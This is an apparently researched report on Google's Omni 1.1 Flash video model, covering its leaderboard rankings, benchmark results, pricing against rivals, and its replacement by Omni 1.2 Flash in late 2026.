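Omni 1.1's nearest rivals on Arena were models from Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, with 1,494 points each, and one from SpaceXAI, with 1,491. Given the margins of error, Arena ranked Omni 1.1 anywhere from first to fifth. ByteDance's best model had 1,482 points and MiniMax's had 1,462, which means Omni 1.1 would beat MiniMax's in about 58% of votes. Omni 1.1 had a larger lead over Google's older models, presumably versions of Veo, the best of which had 1,364 points.

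Early scores can also change as more votes come in. The original Omni Flash had 1,527 points from 2,649 votes in June, according to Agentpedia (2026), and its score had fallen by 16 points by September. Omni 1.1's score in early September was based on even fewer votes.

### Image-to-video on two boards

In image-to-video, voters compare clips that start from the same picture. Press reports at release put Omni 1.1 second, behind MiniMax H3. By December 1, it was fifth with 1,488 points, according to Arena (2026). Two of the four models above it, Google's Omni 1.2 Flash (1,510) and Kling 4.0 (1,498), were newer.

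Omni 1.1 was 22 points behind the leader and 22 ahead of the original Omni Flash, which was ninth. It should therefore win about 53% of votes against its predecessor. This lead is larger than in text-to-video, so Omni 1.1 may be slightly better at animating pictures, but the December list gives no margins of error.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a similar ranking. Its voters are evaluators it has vetted, while Arena's are members of the public. It has separate boards for videos with and without sound. In late October, Omni 1.1 ranked fourth on the board with sound, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, with 1,132 points from 3,368 samples. The table shows five leading models that appear on both boards.

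| Model | Arena, December 1 | Artificial Analysis, late October |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1,495 | 1,140 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,495 | 1,138 |
| Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,488 | 1,132 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,483 | 1,127 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,479 | 1,121 |

Arena's scores were about 355 points higher than Artificial Analysis's, but the boards use different starting points, so only the gaps between models can be compared. Omni 1.1 was 7 points behind H3 on one board and 8 on the other. It ranked fourth on one and fifth on the other because the boards include different competitors. FLUX 3 Max, from Black Forest Labs, was above it on Artificial Analysis, while Omni 1.2 and Kling 4.0 were above it on Arena.

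The order matches partly by luck. Artificial Analysis gives Omni 1.1 a margin of error of 17 points and a possible rank from first to seventh. Even the 19-point gap between H3 and Seedance 2.0 means the higher-rated model would win only 53% of comparisons.

Artificial Analysis' scores from August and October can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. On August 24, the original Omni Flash had 1,182 points on the company's *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, 50 more than Omni 1.1 had in October. But the older board set Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1,000 points, while the newer one sets Kling 3.0 at 1,000. Each version's lead over the models that appear on both boards is a better comparison. The original led Kling 3.0 by 110 points, and Omni 1.1 led it by 132, but the lead over Grok Imagine Video 1.5 shrank from 71 points to 65. The voters also differed, so these figures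 can't establish whether Omni 1.1 was better than the original.

The August boards suggest a weakness in sound. The original Omni Flash ranked first without sound, 28 points ahead of Seedance 2.0, but third with sound, 9 points behind Seedance 2.0. Voters apparently liked Omni's pictures more than its soundtracks, or liked Seedance's soundtracks better. However, invideo's *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026) reports that the original Omni Flash led the company's ranking for text-to-video with sound in early August, though by only three points over H3.

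### Editing and Google's own comparisons

The public votes on editing are for the original Omni Flash. In late June, Arena's editing board had Seedance 2.0 first with 1,377 points and Omni Flash second with 1,347, based on only 998 votes for Omni. With that lead, Seedance should win about 54% of votes between the two. Omni was far ahead of Runway's Gen-4 Aleph, a specialised editing model, which came last of seven with 1,194. Arena's changelog up to late October doesn't list Omni 1.1 as an addition to this board.

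Google also ran its own comparisons of the original model, in which people rated videos from Omni and its rivals. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* gives the size of three of these comparisons. On its product page, Google DeepMind claims "exceptional results" for editing and for generating video from text, images and references.

| Task | Examples | Omni Flash's result |
|---|---|---|
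| Editing a video | 504 | First for overall preference and following instructions |
| Video from text (Meta's MovieGenBench prompts) | 1,003 | First for overall preference and following instructions |
| Video from an image (VBench I2V) | 355 | Tied for first with Grok Imagine Video and Kling |

The result for text agrees with Arena's, but for editing, Arena's voters preferred Seedance 2.0. Different examples, raters or competitors could explain the disagreement. Google designed its comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so Arena's result deserves more weight, even with fewer than a thousand votes for Omni. Meta's prompts are at least public, so another company could repeat that test.

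The number of examples also limits what the tests can detect. With one rating for each of 504 edits, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, slightly larger than Seedance's expected advantage on Arena.

### A test with many fixed pictures

Academic tests use set tasks, which makes it easier to see a model's strengths and weaknesses. *KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine systems, including the original Omni Flash, follow a series of keyframes, which are pictures that should appear in the video at particular moments. Some of the researchers work on Kling, one of Omni's rivals.

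The benchmark has 386 cases, each with 3, 6, 9 or 12 keyframes. Some require one continuous shot and others several. A model has time to move between 12 keyframes in a 30-second video, but in a ten-second one it has less than a second for each. The prompts come in a short version, which gives little more than the story and the order of the keyframes, and a detailed version, which describes what happens in each part and how the camera moves.

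To score a video, the researchers' software has to find each keyframe in it:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro divides the video into shots and works out when each keyframe should appear.
2. The software compares the keyframe with every frame in that part of the video. It uses DINOv3, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content have similar lists.
3. A frame counts as a match only if its content is similar enough and it also passes at least one of two tests that compare the pictures more directly, pixel by pixel or by local structure.
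4. If several frames pass, the software picks the one with the most similar content. If none does, the model has missed that keyframe.

Without the second check, a model could pass by showing the right woman in the right kitchen from the wrong angle. The researchers also scored whether the keyframes appeared in the right order and at the right time, whether they stayed on screen and whether they appeared more than once. They measured general video quality separately. GPT-5.5 wrote a checklist for each case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the video against it, with help from specialised software for some measures.

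Omni Flash came second overall with 0.744 out of 1, behind Seedance 2.0 with 0.807. It had the best score for video quality, 0.861, but only 0.483 for keyframe fidelity, which measures whether the required pictures appear in the video and how accurately.

This was in July, before Omni had first and last frame control, so the model presumably treated the pictures as references. Omni 1.1 might do better because it can fix the first and last frames, but it still has no documented way to fix one in between. A developer with 12 keyframes would have to make 11 shots and join them. Each shot must be at least three seconds long, so the video would last at least 33 seconds.

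Other systems had the opposite problem. Tang and colleagues found that models which follow the keyframes closely often join them with abrupt or implausible transitions. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fixed the last frame of a shot. Detailed camera instructions rarely produced a continuous shot, so a phrase like "no jump cuts" may not prevent them.

Omni's high score for quality came from a Google model, which may be biased towards the kind of video that another Google model makes. The Kling researchers had no obvious reason to favour Omni, but scores from human raters would have been more convincing.

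### A test with references

*OmniVBench* (September 2026) is a benchmark for making videos from references. It calls the model "Gemini Omni", which could mean the original or Omni 1.1. The scores combine how faithfully a video follows the references, how well it carries out the instructions and how good it looks.

| What the task tests | Gemini Omni | Kling 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 75.02 | 75.99 |
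| Motion | 62.25 | 64.20 |
| Style | 69.24 | 55.90 |
| Structure | 70.13 | 71.12 |
| Narrative | 75.11 | 68.59 |
| Several pieces of content | 73.36 | 75.98 |
| A mixture of the above | 70.18 | 68.33 |
| Average | 70.76 | 68.59 |

Gemini Omni did better on average, but Kling 3.0 Omni won four of the seven tasks, each by less than three points. Most of Gemini's advantage comes from the style task. Without it, Gemini would average 71.0 and Kling 70.7. Someone who wants a video in the style of a particular painting therefore has good reason to choose Gemini over Kling, but there is little reason to prefer either for a video that uses a character from a picture.

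Motion was Gemini's weakest task. Google's video of three dancing animals is supposed to demonstrate this skill, so most users may get worse results than that example. Copying movement seems to be hard for other models too, since Kling scored only two points higher and Bernini, an open-source model, scored 55.92.

The open-source model Bernini scored 69.44 for structure, less than a point below Gemini, but only 42.02 for narrative, 33 points below. A free model might therefore be good enough for keeping to a supplied layout, but using one to make a story from several references would be much riskier.

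### What votes on one clip leave out

The Arena and Artificial Analysis scores don't cover most of the features that were new in August. A video that starts from one picture doesn't test whether a model can reach a fixed last frame, and a ten-second clip doesn't show whether a grey coat stays grey through a 40-second scene. Arena's votes probably don't test the 4K output either, because its listed cost for an Omni 1.1 video is $1.00, about the price of ten seconds at 720p.

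Voters also compare one take from each model, not the best of several. As an invented example, suppose that every take from model A rates 6 out of 10, while a third of model B's takes rate 9 and the rest rate 3. Model A would win two-thirds of the votes and have a score about 120 points higher. But someone who makes four takes with model B has an 80% chance of getting at least one that rates 9. The right choice depends on how many takes the user can afford and whether anyone has time to watch them. An app that sends its customers the first result would do better with model A.

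The evidence on how many attempts each model needs is slight. Agentpedia describes a test in which a creator known as Alpha Mom asked four models for a stunt where someone jumps off a bridge. The original Omni Flash needed seven attempts to produce a usable take, and Seedance 2.0 needed four. At Arena's December costs of $1.00 per video for Omni and $1.51 for Seedance, the shot would cost $7.00 with Omni and $6.04 with Seedance.

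One shot can't establish a success rate. If both models succeeded in one take out of five, one could easily need seven attempts and the other four. But the creator also complained specifically that the physics and logic of the action in Omni's video were clearly wrong, though the movement was decent. Action also went wrong in Segmind's test of Omni 1.1, where a woman who was supposed to walk stood still. In a second stunt test, with a heroine in the style of Lara Croft, Alpha Mom thought Omni's physics worked well but found the motion slightly slow. Seedance came first and Omni second in both stunt tests.

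### Longer clips, open weights and price

Seedance 2.5 reportedly makes clips of up to 30 seconds in 4K and accepts up to 50 references. Omni 1.1 can reach 30 seconds only by extending a ten-second clip twice, and on the Agent Platform it accepts ten images and three videos. Generating all 30 seconds in one pass avoids joins between segments and lets the model plan the whole scene at once, but a mistake near the end may mean paying for the full clip again.

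Those 30 seconds are expensive. The table shows the prices Artificial Analysis listed in late October for one minute of 1080p video bought directly from each model's developer.

| Model | Price per minute |
|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Max | $2.55 |
| MiniMax H3 | $4.80 |
| Omni 1.1 Flash | $9.12 |
| Kling 3.0 (Pro) | $10.08 |
| Wan 3.0 | $12.00 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $22.45 |
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 |
| Seedance 2.5 | $34.12 |

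At these prices, a 30-second scene costs $17.06 with Seedance 2.5 and $4.56 with Omni 1.1, excluding any charge for the prior footage. Making the scene three times with Omni would still cost less. Voters rate the two models almost equally on short clips, so Seedance's advantage must come from its longer takes and extra references.

MiniMax H3 is a more direct threat to Omni because it costs about half as much and scores slightly higher. Arena lists H3 as the more expensive model, at $1.30 per video against $1.00 for Omni 1.1, but its H3 price may be out of date. It matches the cost of ten seconds at $7.80 per minute, the price Artificial Analysis listed in August.

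H3 also has open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers, subject to MiniMax's licence. That could suit a business that isn't allowed to send its footage to Google's servers, or one that worries about Google withdrawing a preview. Such a business would need powerful hardware and have to handle safety checks itself.

Kling 3.0 generates 4K video directly at up to 60 frames a second, according to Agentpedia, while Omni enlarges a smaller video to 4K and outputs 24 frames a second. The difference should be easiest to see in fast movement and fine detail. Agentpedia lists Kling's longest clips at about ten seconds, the same as Omni's.

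Runway's strength is editing longer footage. With its Aleph 2.0 model, a user can edit one frame and have the model apply the change across several shots, in footage up to 30 seconds long at 1080p, according to the website RCTV. In the Gemini API, Omni accepts only ten seconds of uploaded video for editing. A filmmaker with a 25-second scene would have to cut it into three parts and edit each one separately, and the results might not match. A character's new coat, for example, could differ in colour between parts. Aleph 2.0 is newer than the model that came last on Arena's editing board.

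OpenAI was leaving this market and was due to close the developer interface to its Sora 2 models on September 24, less than a month after Google released Omni 1.1. Sora 2 Pro could make 25-second clips, longer than any single clip from Omni, at $0.30 to $0.70 per second. The standard Sora 2 model was limited to 12 seconds and 720p and cost $0.10 per second, so developers using it could switch to Omni for about the same price.

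## From September to December 2026

Omni 1.1 Flash was Google's newest video model for ten weeks. During that time, Google shut down the June preview of Omni and set a date for ending the Veo 3.1 previews. On November 5, it released Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes longer clips at a lower price, and gave developers four weeks' notice that requests for 1.1 would go to the new model.

### The end of the older previews

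When Google released Omni 1.1 in August, it said it would deprecate the June preview on September 30. Developers had 34 days to switch and little reason to wait, since 720p video cost the same on both. By about the start of November, Google listed the preview as shut down, which goes further than deprecation, since that often means only that a company advises against using a product. In July, Google Cloud had given the same preview a later retirement date on its Agent Platform, June 30, 2027.

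Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that until late September Google had announced no shutdown date for the three Veo 3.1 previews in the Gemini API (the full model, Fast, and a cheaper version called Lite). Its September 30 entry gives October 22 as the date for all three. Google added Omni 1.1 Flash to the same entries, evidently as a replacement. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's notes, has no entry from October 27 onwards on whether the shutdown happened on time.

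Developers who had followed Google's advice to move from Veo 3 to the Veo 3.1 previews fared worst. They had to leave Veo 3 by June 30, then move again less than four months later. Six weeks after that, Google planned to replace Omni 1.1 as well.

The Agent Platform was another way to keep using Veo, since it offered finished versions of Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast. In May, Google Cloud's *model versions* listed no retirement date for either. But extended videos have to be much shorter on the Agent Platform than in the Gemini API.

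### Moving from Veo to Omni 1.1

The table compares the two models in the Gemini API.

| | Veo 3.1 preview | Omni 1.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single clip | 8 s | 10 s |
| Longest extended video | 148 s | 40 s |
| Footage used for each extension | Last second | Up to the last 10 s |
| 1080p and 4K | 8-second clips only | Clips of 3 to 10 s |
| Editing a clip by instruction | No | Yes |
| Setting a seed | Yes | Not documented |
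| One second of 720p with sound | $0.40, or about $0.10 with Fast | $0.10 |

Developers who made short adverts with the full Veo model benefited from almost every change. The price of an eight-second 720p clip fell from $3.20 to $0.81, and they could ask Omni to edit a clip, for example to change the colour of a coat. Users of Veo 3.1 Fast gained the same features but saved no money, and they paid more for 1080p video.

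The main loss was video length. Veo could continue a single shot for two minutes, while the same shot would need at least three separate Omni videos joined in an editing program. Developers also lost Veo's discount for silent video, which mattered if they planned to add their own music.

Developers switching from Veo to Omni had to change more than the model name. A program written for Veo starts a job and keeps checking whether the video is ready, while the sample program in Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* sends one request and saves the video from the reply. Developers also needed to check their prompts, because Omni tends to add cuts unless the user asks for a continuous shot.

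### Additions to the Agent Platform in September

Businesses on Google Cloud got two improvements to Omni in September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). From September 2, they could reserve computing capacity for the model, which makes delays less likely when many other customers are using it.

On September 17, Google Cloud added storage and streaming for video generation as a preview. With storage on, Google's server temporarily keeps a generated video and the state of the conversation. Users can then refer to the video by its ID in follow-up edits, as they already could in the Gemini API.

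A "streamed" video arrives only once it is finished, but the server keeps the connection open and sends progress updates while the model works. The updates are most useful for 4K clips, because an app can show users the progress during a long wait. In Segmind's test, a five-second 4K clip took more than four and a half minutes.

### Omni 1.2 Flash

In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), Google announced 15-second videos, better consistency and a 30% lower price. The model was generally available at launch in the Gemini API and the Agent Platform, where 1.1 had been only a preview. Google also doubled the rate limits for paying developers.

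According to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026), only AI Ultra subscribers could use the new model in the Gemini app at first. People without a subscription could try it in Flow and make 15-second videos in Google Vids, though it was unclear whether they got all the model's other features.

Google promised more natural speech and better lip movements. Users can also give each speaking character a separate voice, according to *Google が Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash を発表。動画は最大 15 秒に、料金は 30% 引き下げ* (2026), a report from the Japanese technology website HelenTech. The report adds that the model makes fewer unwanted cuts during long camera moves, such as a drone flight or a circle around a subject.

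Users of 1.1 could already edit a video turn by turn without starting over, though Oberoi presents this as a step forward from 1.1. The clearer change is that users can now edit a whole 15-second video at once. On the Agent Platform, they can also supply up to two reference images with an edit, for example to show the exact jacket an actor should wear.

HelenTech lists the kinds of edits Google has in mind: replacing a product or background, changing the light or weather, and switching between landscape and portrait. To switch from landscape to portrait, the model has to generate new scenery above and below the original picture unless the subject is narrow, because cropping keeps less than a third of the frame.

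### Longer clips, but shorter scenes

A single clip can now last up to 15 seconds, and users can choose any whole number of seconds from three upwards. The old ten-second maximum still applies to shots with fixed first and last frames and to each extension.

The maximum total length of an extended video in the Gemini API fell from 40 seconds with Omni 1.1 to 30 with Omni 1.2, according to Releasebot. Google hasn't explained the reduction. A developer who needs 40 seconds could upload the last ten seconds of a finished scene, extend them and join the pieces. But if Google has kept its rules for 1.1, this won't work in most of Europe or for a scene where someone has to keep talking.

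The longer first clip reduces the number of joins only for some scene lengths. A 25-second scene needs one extension with 1.2 and two with 1.1, while a 30-second scene needs two with either model.

A longer clip can also make it harder to bring back something that has left the picture, because an extension still uses only the last ten seconds. If a red suitcase leaves the picture after four seconds of a 15-second clip, the first extension has no footage of it. With a ten-second clip from 1.1, the first extension would have had that footage. On the Agent Platform, users can remedy this by supplying a picture of the suitcase, since 1.2 accepts up to two reference images with an extension.

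### Whether 1.2 drifts less

In a passage that Oberoi quotes, Google says characters, products and settings stay more consistent in 1.2, with "less visual drift or morphing across motion and camera transitions". Google says this is true of extended videos as well as single clips. In its release notes, Google also mentions better consistency with up to six reference images.

The example in HelenTech is a virtual fitting room. Omni used a photograph of a model and pictures of the front and back of three outfits to make a 15-second video of the model wearing them. This is a good test of consistency because anyone selling a shirt would easily notice the wrong pattern on its back. But it is one video, chosen by Google, and it doesn't involve extending a scene.

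Neither Google's release notes nor the press reports give a measurement of drift. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory's page on the model, reports finding no independent test. Arena's voters slightly preferred 1.2 to 1.1 for animating a picture, but they judged short clips, and drift is mostly a problem in longer videos. The fairest test would extend the same clips to 30 seconds with both models and compare the faces and clothes at the end.

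### What 15 seconds cost

Google cut the price of video output by 31.4%, from $17.50 to $12.00 per million tokens. A second of 720p video still counts as 5,792 tokens, so it now costs about $0.070. The per-second prices in TrustList also match the old token counts at the other sizes.

| Size | Omni 1.1, per second | Omni 1.2, per second | Omni 1.2, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | $0.034 | $0.023 | $0.35 |
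| 720p | $0.101 | $0.070 | $1.04 |
| 1080p | $0.152 | $0.104 | $1.56 |
| 4K | $0.304 | $0.209 | $3.13 |

A 15-second clip from 1.2 therefore costs three cents more at 720p than a ten-second clip from 1.1. To get a 15-second clip from 1.1, a developer had to make a ten-second clip and extend it by five seconds. That cost $1.52, or about $1.61 if Google charged for the prior footage as input.

The new price also removes a reason to prefer Veo 3.1 Fast, which costs $7.20 a minute at 1080p. MiniMax H3 is still cheaper than Omni 1.2, at $4.80 for a minute of 1080p video by the price Artificial Analysis listed in October, compared with $6.26.

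Making a 15-second clip in stages can cost less than making it in one go, because one mistake can spoil all 15 seconds. Suppose that each five-second stretch has an 80% chance of coming out well (an invented figure). A clip made in one go is then good 51% of the time, and a good one costs $2.04 on average. Making ten seconds first, redoing them until they are good, and then adding five in the same way costs about $1.63, including a charge for the prior footage. The single clip is still better for a continuous movement, where viewers might notice the join.

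TrustList lists a maximum output of 65,536 tokens for 1.2, but 15 seconds of 720p video, the advertised length, is 86,880 tokens at Google's billing rate. Either the listing is wrong or the limit is measured in something other than the tokens Google bills.

### Enlarging the draft that the user chose

With Omni 1.1, the final clip could be a different take from its 360p draft, and Google offered no way to upscale a finished video. Omni 1.2 has a separate upscaling task on the Agent Platform. It enlarges 360p video to 720p or 1080p, and 720p video to 1080p or 4K. The task works from the existing video, so the performance in it should stay the same.

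This makes 360p drafts much more useful. A director can make ten versions of a watchmaker lowering a gear into a watch, then enlarge only the one with the best hand movement. The documented options don't include a direct jump from 360p to 4K, so 720p drafts are better for anyone who needs 4K.

Google Cloud announced the upscaler in its release notes but gave no price. Four ten-second drafts cost $0.93 at 360p or $2.78 at 720p. If Google charged as much for upscaling as for a new 4K clip, four 720p drafts and one 4K version would cost $4.87. The nearest equivalent with 1.1 cost $7.10 and relied on a seed that Google's guide didn't mention.

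Google Cloud now also documents a seed parameter and says it makes outputs reproducible, a stronger promise than Google makes for seeds in Veo. Reproducible outputs would help a developer recreate a lost file or check that an app still works as before. Google doesn't promise that the same seed gives the same take at different resolutions, and Segmind found that 1.1 gave a different take at 360p.

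Google's release notes for the Gemini API mention neither the upscaler nor the seed. However, HelenTech reports advice to draft at 360p or 720p, correct details through edits and then upscale the best video, and it doesn't limit this advice to the Agent Platform. Developers who use the Gemini API may therefore have the upscaler too.

### Omni 1.1 in December

According to the notice of November 5, Google would redirect Gemini API requests for Omni 1.1 to Omni 1.2 from December 3, at the newer model's prices. Releasebot shows no later notice that confirms or postpones the change. If it went ahead as planned, developers can still use the name `gemini-omni-1.1-flash`, but the videos come from 1.2. Omni 1.1 would then have been available through the API for 14 weeks.

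That was a short time for a model Google had called ready for production, but it was not unusual for Google in late 2026. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, a text model, in the same way after eight weeks.

With automatic routing, programs that request 1.1 keep working, and their owners may notice only a smaller bill. When Google shut down the June preview, programs that still used it presumably received errors, so their owners at least knew something had changed. Programs that build 40-second scenes will exceed the new 30-second limit, however, and prompts carefully adjusted for 1.1 may give different results. TrustList advised teams with fixed prompts to try them on 1.2 before the change.

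The change also makes 1.1 harder to study, because anyone who later repeats Segmind's watchmaker test through the Gemini API will be testing 1.2, even if their program specifies 1.1.

The routing notice covers only the Gemini API. On the Agent Platform, 1.1 has its own name, `gemini-omni-1.1-flash-preview`, and Google Cloud's release notes up to November 23 list no retirement date for it. Businesses could therefore probably still use the original 1.1 model there in early December, though Google could withdraw it at short notice because it is a preview.
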